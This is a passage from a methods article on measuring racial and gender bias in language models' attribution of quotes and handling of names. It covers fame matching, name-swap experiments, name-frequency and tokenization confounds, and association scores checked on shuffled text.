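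To check the balance, they calculated a standardized mean difference for each label, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. They cite 0.1 and 0.25 as reasonable limits. If 10% of one group and 7% of the other have a label, the standardized difference is 0.03 / 0.28, or about 0.11, slightly above the stricter limit.

They also tested six matching methods on groups where they expected no bias. They drew either 1,000 biographies at random or 500 from a single category, such as football players from Pennsylvania. A good method should find comparison articles with similar lengths, vocabulary and topics. Over 100 simulations of each kind, the method with the compromise divisor did best overall. A quote test can use the same check to reveal gaps that the matching itself creates.

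Matching changed the results for article length considerably. The comparison group consists of Americans whose articles don't mark them as belonging to a racial minority, and Field and colleagues estimate that about 90% of them are White:

| Average length in words | Before: target group | Before: comparison | After: target group | After: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 737.5 | 711.4 | 792.3 | 854.1 |
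| African American | 902.0 | 711.4 | 942.9 | 959.2 |
| Hispanic/Latinx American | 972.5 | 711.4 | 1,017.2 | 1,026.8 |

Before matching, articles about all three groups were significantly longer than the comparison articles. After matching, articles about Asian Americans were significantly shorter, by 62 words, and the other two differences were no longer significant. The change for Asian Americans came mostly from the comparison group, whose average rose by 143 words once it contained only people with similar labels. The Asian American average also rose, by 55 words, because about a quarter of those articles had no acceptable match and were dropped, so the comparisons before and after matching cover slightly different people.

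The method has limits that would carry over to quotes. If editors label some groups' articles less thoroughly, the matches for those groups will be worse. Traits that no editor recorded also stay uncontrolled. Field and colleagues don't claim their results are causal. About a quarter of the authors in AttriBench's intersectional dataset have no gender label from Wikidata, and many of them probably have no Wikipedia article to take categories from. A tester would also have to remove labels that name a race or gender, because otherwise a Black woman's best match could never be a White man.

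### A checklist for the matched dataset

Most of these checks need only the answers already collected and some extra information about the authors. The tester should choose the cutoffs before looking at the gaps and publish every result.

1. **Second fame measure.** Compare the matched groups' averages and spreads on Dolma counts or page views. Noise alone predicts a difference of about (1 − r) times the original gap in fame, so a much larger one points to a bias in the search hits.
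2. **Assumed reliability.** Recalculate the gap for reliabilities from 0.5 to 0.95, using each model's own slope, and report the value at which the gap would disappear.
3. **Shared names.** Drop every matched set that contains an author with a well-known namesake.
4. **Other traits.** Report standardized differences for birth year, occupation, original language, subject and quote length. For any above 0.1, recalculate the gap among authors who are alike on that trait.
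5. **Most repeated quotes.** Remove the tenth of quotes with the highest co-occurrence counts, in case a few very popular lines produce the gap.
6. **Fake groups.** Draw a sample of White men whose Dolma counts are as low as Black women's, match them with other White men on search hits, and compare accuracy. Race and gender are the same on both sides, so a gap larger than chance would show that the matching leaves other differences uncontrolled.
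7. **Missing traits.** State how common an unmeasured trait would have to be in each group, and how much it would have to raise recall, to explain the gap that remains.

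## Tests that change or compare only the name

Even closely matched authors wrote different quotes. A name-swap test avoids this problem by giving the model the same quote twice and changing only the author's name. If the model treats the two versions differently, the quote's subject, age or popularity can't be the reason.

The design comes from hiring research. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004 that job applicants whose names were associated with White Americans received about 50% more callbacks than comparable applicants whose names were associated with Black Americans, as Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) recount in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*

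A name swap measures how a model reacts to a name in the prompt. It can't test whether the model recalls who wrote a quote, because the name is then the answer. AttriBench only partly shows how models react to names. When given the author's name, Llama-4 Maverick omitted or misnamed Black women about ten percentage points more often than White men. It may have reacted to the race or gender the names suggested, or it may have recognized more of the men. A tester could separate these explanations by attributing newly written sentences to invented authors, whom the model can't recognize.

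### Choosing references

Jiangen He (2026), in *Who Gets Cited?*, tested whether an author's apparent gender affects which papers a model selects. The experiment used 660 research articles from 22 fields. Each model read an article's title and abstract, along with those of 20, 30 or 48 papers the article cites, and usually had to pick the ten most relevant. Invented authors, either all men or all women, replaced the real ones.

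The experiment rotated the names so that differences in paper quality would not favor one gender. A list of 20 papers, five of them under women's names, had four versions, with the women's names on a different five papers in each. Every paper therefore appeared once under women's names and three times under men's, always in the same position.

The score compares how often the model selected papers under each gender's names, per appearance:

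score = (men's rate − women's rate) / (men's rate + women's rate)

A score of 0.03 means that the model selected papers about 6% more often under men's names. The averages over all fields were:

| | Mostly men's names in the list | Mostly women's names in the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.020 | −0.021 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.016 | −0.030 |

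GPT-4o favored men in both kinds of list, while the two Claude models favored whichever gender was in the majority. Averaging a row's two scores gives the preference for men, and halving their difference gives the preference for the majority. GPT-4o's preference for men is about 0.026 and its preference for the majority is about 0.006. For Claude Sonnet, the figures are about zero and 0.021. A tester who used only lists with mostly male authors would have concluded that all four models prefer men.

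When the list was evenly split, no model showed a significant preference. That is surprising for GPT-4o, because a steady preference for men's names should appear with an even list too. An even list needs two versions instead of four, so the comparison may have had too few answers to detect a small effect.

Adding an instruction not to favor men or the majority made little difference. The gaps were smallest in the social sciences, where GPT-4o scored 0.021 with mostly men's names and 0.007 with mostly women's.

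Memorization could still affect these results. Many of the cited papers, as He notes, came out before the models' training ended. If a model has memorized that men wrote a paper, men's names will match what it memorized better than women's names will, even though both sets are invented. Using newly written abstracts would remove this problem.

### Judging one claim at a time

A much larger test found almost no effect of authors' names. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduced AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that attach real or fabricated citations to true and false claims. The fabricated citations use surnames from a list sorted by country. The researchers compared how often each model's responses were false for surnames from seven world regions.

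For the three small open models that answered every prompt, the rates for the highest and lowest regions differed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. If 30% of responses were false and the roughly 110,000 prompts with fabricated citations were split evenly among the regions, chance would produce a difference of about one point, so any real effect is probably small.

The evidence is weaker for the other four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, which answered only about 15,000 prompts each. Khurana and colleagues attribute these models' wider differences to the smaller sample. This is plausible because chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest regions by about four points. But a sample this small could also hide a real effect of two or three points.

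The result is consistent with the reference experiment. Most of the citations give a surname followed by "et al.", which suggests a region but not a gender. The models also judged one claim at a time, whereas the reference experiment made them choose among papers. A slight preference can determine which of two similar papers a model chooses but barely change its judgment of a single claim.

Research on prestige shows a similar contrast. Khurana and colleagues found that a journal's prestige had no consistent effect on how often models gave false responses. But *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that eight models changed 39.2% of their recommendations when only details such as the venue and the authors' institutions were altered. The models tended to switch to papers with more prestigious details, and the venue had the largest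 effect.

A tester can also state an author's group without using a name. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. Some prompts gave no source, and others attributed the statement to a person of a given nationality or to another model. The models largely agreed with one another when they saw no source. When the supposed author was Chinese, all four agreed less with the statements, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a model from a Chinese company.

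Stating the author's nationality avoids the differences in spelling and frequency between names, but it draws more attention to the author's group than a name does. The effect on the model's output may therefore be larger than in ordinary use.

### Rare and common names

Name-swap tests remove differences between quotes, but frequency can still confound them. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted 3,757 American first names in the training text of four older models, using reconstructions where the original text wasn't public. The median counts in C4, a large collection of web text, were:

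| Predominant group | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| White | 41,710 | 163,014 |
| Asian | 32,257 | 66,661 |
| Black | 16,843 | 125,743 |
| Hispanic | 13,149 | 30,760 |

The median for White men's names is almost ten times the median for Black women's, while search hits for the two groups differ threefold in AttriBench's source collection. A tester who picks typical names from each group may therefore create a larger imbalance than the one that matching on fame was meant to remove.

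A name's frequency affects how a model processes it. BERT, a Google model from 2018, represented 62% of White men's names as a single token but only 8% of Black women's, and split the rest into several tokens. In all four models, the internal representation of a rare name changed less from one sentence to another. Wolfe and Caliskan interpreted this as overfitting, meaning the model relies too heavily on the few contexts in which it has seen the name. But that interpretation depended on a second result, which disappeared after *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) corrected an error in the code.

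The link between frequency and bias was much less consistent. In BERT, more common names from minority groups were closer to pleasant words, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The correlation disappeared (−0.02) when the researchers used a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Even with the longer list, it was close to zero in two of the other models. In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more strongly it was associated with family rather than career. Higher frequency can therefore reduce one kind of measured bias and increase another, so a tester can't assume it always distorts results in the same direction.

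Jeoung et al. (2023), in *Examining the Causal Impact of First Names on Language Models*, found that newer models also made different predictions for rare names than for common ones. In October 2026, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared popularity directly with age, gender and race. They collected 300,000 answers by asking five small open models which of two first names better fit the blank in each of 30 sentences, such as one about a person who had just turned 45.

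The table gives the factor by which each trait multiplies the odds that a model picks a name, calculated from the published coefficients. Values above 1 favor names with the trait:

| Model family | Male | Older | Popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.65 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.20 |
| Qwen | 0.61 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Llama | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Gemma | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
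| Mistral | 0.45 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Bhetwal and colleagues rank gender as the strongest influence, followed by age, popularity and race. Popularity clearly mattered more than race in three of the five models. Giving Phi a name that was both more popular and more associated with White people would raise the odds by a factor of 1.79 × 1.20 = 2.15. A tester who ignored popularity would attribute the whole increase to race.

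The ranking is approximate because it depends on the scale used for each trait. The names came from the 500 most popular in each decade and gender, so the study can't show how models treat truly rare ones. Some of the preference for older names is correct, since a person celebrating a 45th birthday is more likely to have a name from the 1980s than from the 2010s. The order of the two names had a larger effect than any trait. Depending on the model, the odds favored the first name by a factor of 2.5 to 22, so the researchers randomized the order.

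The way researchers choose names can create differences in name frequency between groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026) takes its White and Black first names from a research tradition that selected names by how much more common they were in one group than the other, and its Hispanic names from the most frequent ones in government data. A gap in results between Black and Hispanic names could therefore partly reflect these selection rules.

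Two tests of "Black men's names" may also use entirely different names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared three established lists of Black and White names and found that no name appeared in all three for any group.

### Association scores and shuffled text

Some researchers study names without asking a model any questions. They compare the model's embedding, or vector, for a name or word with its vectors for other words. Words used in similar contexts usually have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and a cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction.

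A simple association score for gender is

score(x) = average cosine of x with women's words − average cosine of x with men's words

The female word set includes "she" and "daughter", and the male set includes "he" and "son". If "nurse" has an average cosine similarity of 0.5 with the female set and 0.3 with the male set, its score is the difference, 0.2, which indicates a female association.

Bias scores based on names can reflect how rare the names are rather than prejudice. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas to measure how closely Black and White names were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. In areas where the score showed more anti-Black bias, residents also showed more bias on a separate psychological test (correlation 0.23). Controlling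 for poverty, education, population and several other factors barely changed the relationship, at 0.22. Controlling only for how often Black names appeared relative to White names reduced it to 0.06, which was no longer significant.

This happens because negative words are rarer than positive ones, and rare words tend to get similar vectors. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in local tweets, so their vectors move closer to those of negative words, whatever people write about them.

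Controlling for frequency doesn't prove that a score is wrong, because frequent words might really appear in more male contexts. To test this possibility, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, calculated gender scores from English Wikipedia with two common methods, GloVe and skip-gram. Very frequent words tended to score as male. They then shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, five separate times, and recalculated the scores.

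Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its context. No word in the shuffled text has a real association with either gender, so a sound method should give scores around zero. But frequent words still scored as male with both methods. Frequency must have caused this, because shuffling preserved nothing else about the words. Unlike a regression, shuffling doesn't require assuming that every relevant factor was included in the right form.

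The likely source is that the gendered words themselves differ in frequency. "He" appears 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, and frequent words tend to have similar vectors. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) tested this by randomly deleting sentences that contained "he". Once "he" was rare enough, GloVe gave "war" and "battle" stronger female scores than "hostess".

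A score based directly on co-occurrence does better. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(x, A) = log [ P(x, A) / (P(x) × P(A)) ]

P(x, A) is the probability that word x appears near any word in set A. If A contains women's words and B contains men's, subtracting PMI(x, B) from PMI(x, A) cancels P(x), the frequency of the word itself, and leaves

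score(x) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

Suppose a word appears 300 times among 3 million neighbors of women's words and 1,000 times among 10 million neighbors of men's words. The rate is one in 10,000 for both, so the score is log 1 = 0, even though the raw counts alone would suggest a male association.

On the shuffled text, this score showed no clear relationship with frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. It is also noisy for rare words and misses indirect associations, such as those that pass through a synonym.

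A tester can also measure how much blind guessing contributes to a quote test by randomly shuffling a model's answers among the quotes and scoring them again. Any accuracy that remains comes from naming certain people often, whatever the quote. In AttriBench's intersectional dataset, no author has more than ten of a group's 1,991 quotes, so even a model that always gave the same name would score at most 0.5% for that group. Blind guessing therefore can't explain White men's ten-point lead. Guesses based on a quote's subject or style could still contribute, and shuffling can't separate them from knowledge of the author because it removes the advantage of both.

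### How to match names

Matching names on frequency helps, but tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can still split equally common names differently. Nayeem and Rafiei give the example of a tokenizer that may keep "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". They examined almost half a million first names with the tokenizers of 12 models. After they adjusted for frequency and length, the odds that at least one tokenizer had a single token for a name were 58% lower for names associated with Black people than for names associated with White people.

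They then paired 200 single-token names with 200 names that took two or three tokens, matching each pair on associated race and gender, the strength of that association, frequency and length. Inside the three main models, single-token names were on average more strongly linked to concepts such as competence and promise. Because the pairs hold race and gender constant, those traits can't explain the difference.

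The effect on answers is less certain. Some of these differences shrank or reversed by the time the models produced output, and Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens had little effect on which names their models chose. Matching names on token count is still an easy precaution.

For a bias test, the tester can apply the same criteria across groups:

1. Collect many names per group and record what share of the people with each name belong to that group. Pair names with similar shares, so that one doesn't signal its group more strongly than the other.
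2. Count each name in a large training corpus such as Dolma. Birth records are a weaker substitute, because a name can be popular among young children and still be rare in text.
3. Pair names from different groups whose counts differ by no more than about 25%, or 0.1 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, and that have the same number of tokens in the model under test.
4. Add surnames by the same rules and search for each full name, to avoid accidentally naming a celebrity. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) found that models scored abstracts differently when famous authors' names or invented CVs accompanied them.
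5. Include swaps between two names from the same group, to show how much a change of name matters when the group stays the same.

The last step matters because almost any edit can change a model's output. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested ColBERTv2, a model that scores how well documents match a search. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", the same profile scored 2.47 under the name Neha and 2.72 under Jasmine. Across a small set of comparisons, swapping names changed scores by 11% on average, but swapping made-up strings of letters changed them by 14%. So the difference between Neha and Jasmine isn't by itself evidence of ethnic bias.

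The number of names also limits precision. Suppose the model's results for names within each group have a standard deviation of four percentage points. With five names per group, the standard error of the gap between groups is at least 4 × √(2/5) = 2.5 points, however many prompts the tester runs. With 50 names per group, that minimum falls to 0.8 points.

Matching also narrows the range of names. Names that strongly signal a Black woman are often rare, so their matches will be uncommon White names, and the results may not apply to common names such as Emily or James.

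### Which test to use

The choice of design depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Whose names do users see? | Random sample of real quotes |
| Does the model recall equally famous authors equally often? | Real quotes by authors matched on fame |
| Does it omit some authors even when the prompt names them? | New text under matched, invented names |
| Does it value the same work differently? | Identical work under matched names, judged alone and in a list |
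| Does a body of text associate a group with certain words? | Co-occurrence score, checked on shuffled text |

For the third question, a tester could adapt an experiment by Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. They gave models source documents, labeled the authors as human or AI, and asked the models to credit the sources in their answers. Adding the labels changed attribution quality by 3% to 18%, and the models could favor documents labeled as human. Replacing the labels with matched names would test for racial and gender bias.

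Running this test on Llama-4 Maverick alongside AttriBench's real authors would help explain the model's ten-point gap. If the gap disappeared with invented names, the likely cause would be that the model recognizes more of the real White men. If the gap remained, the names themselves would be affecting the model's answers.
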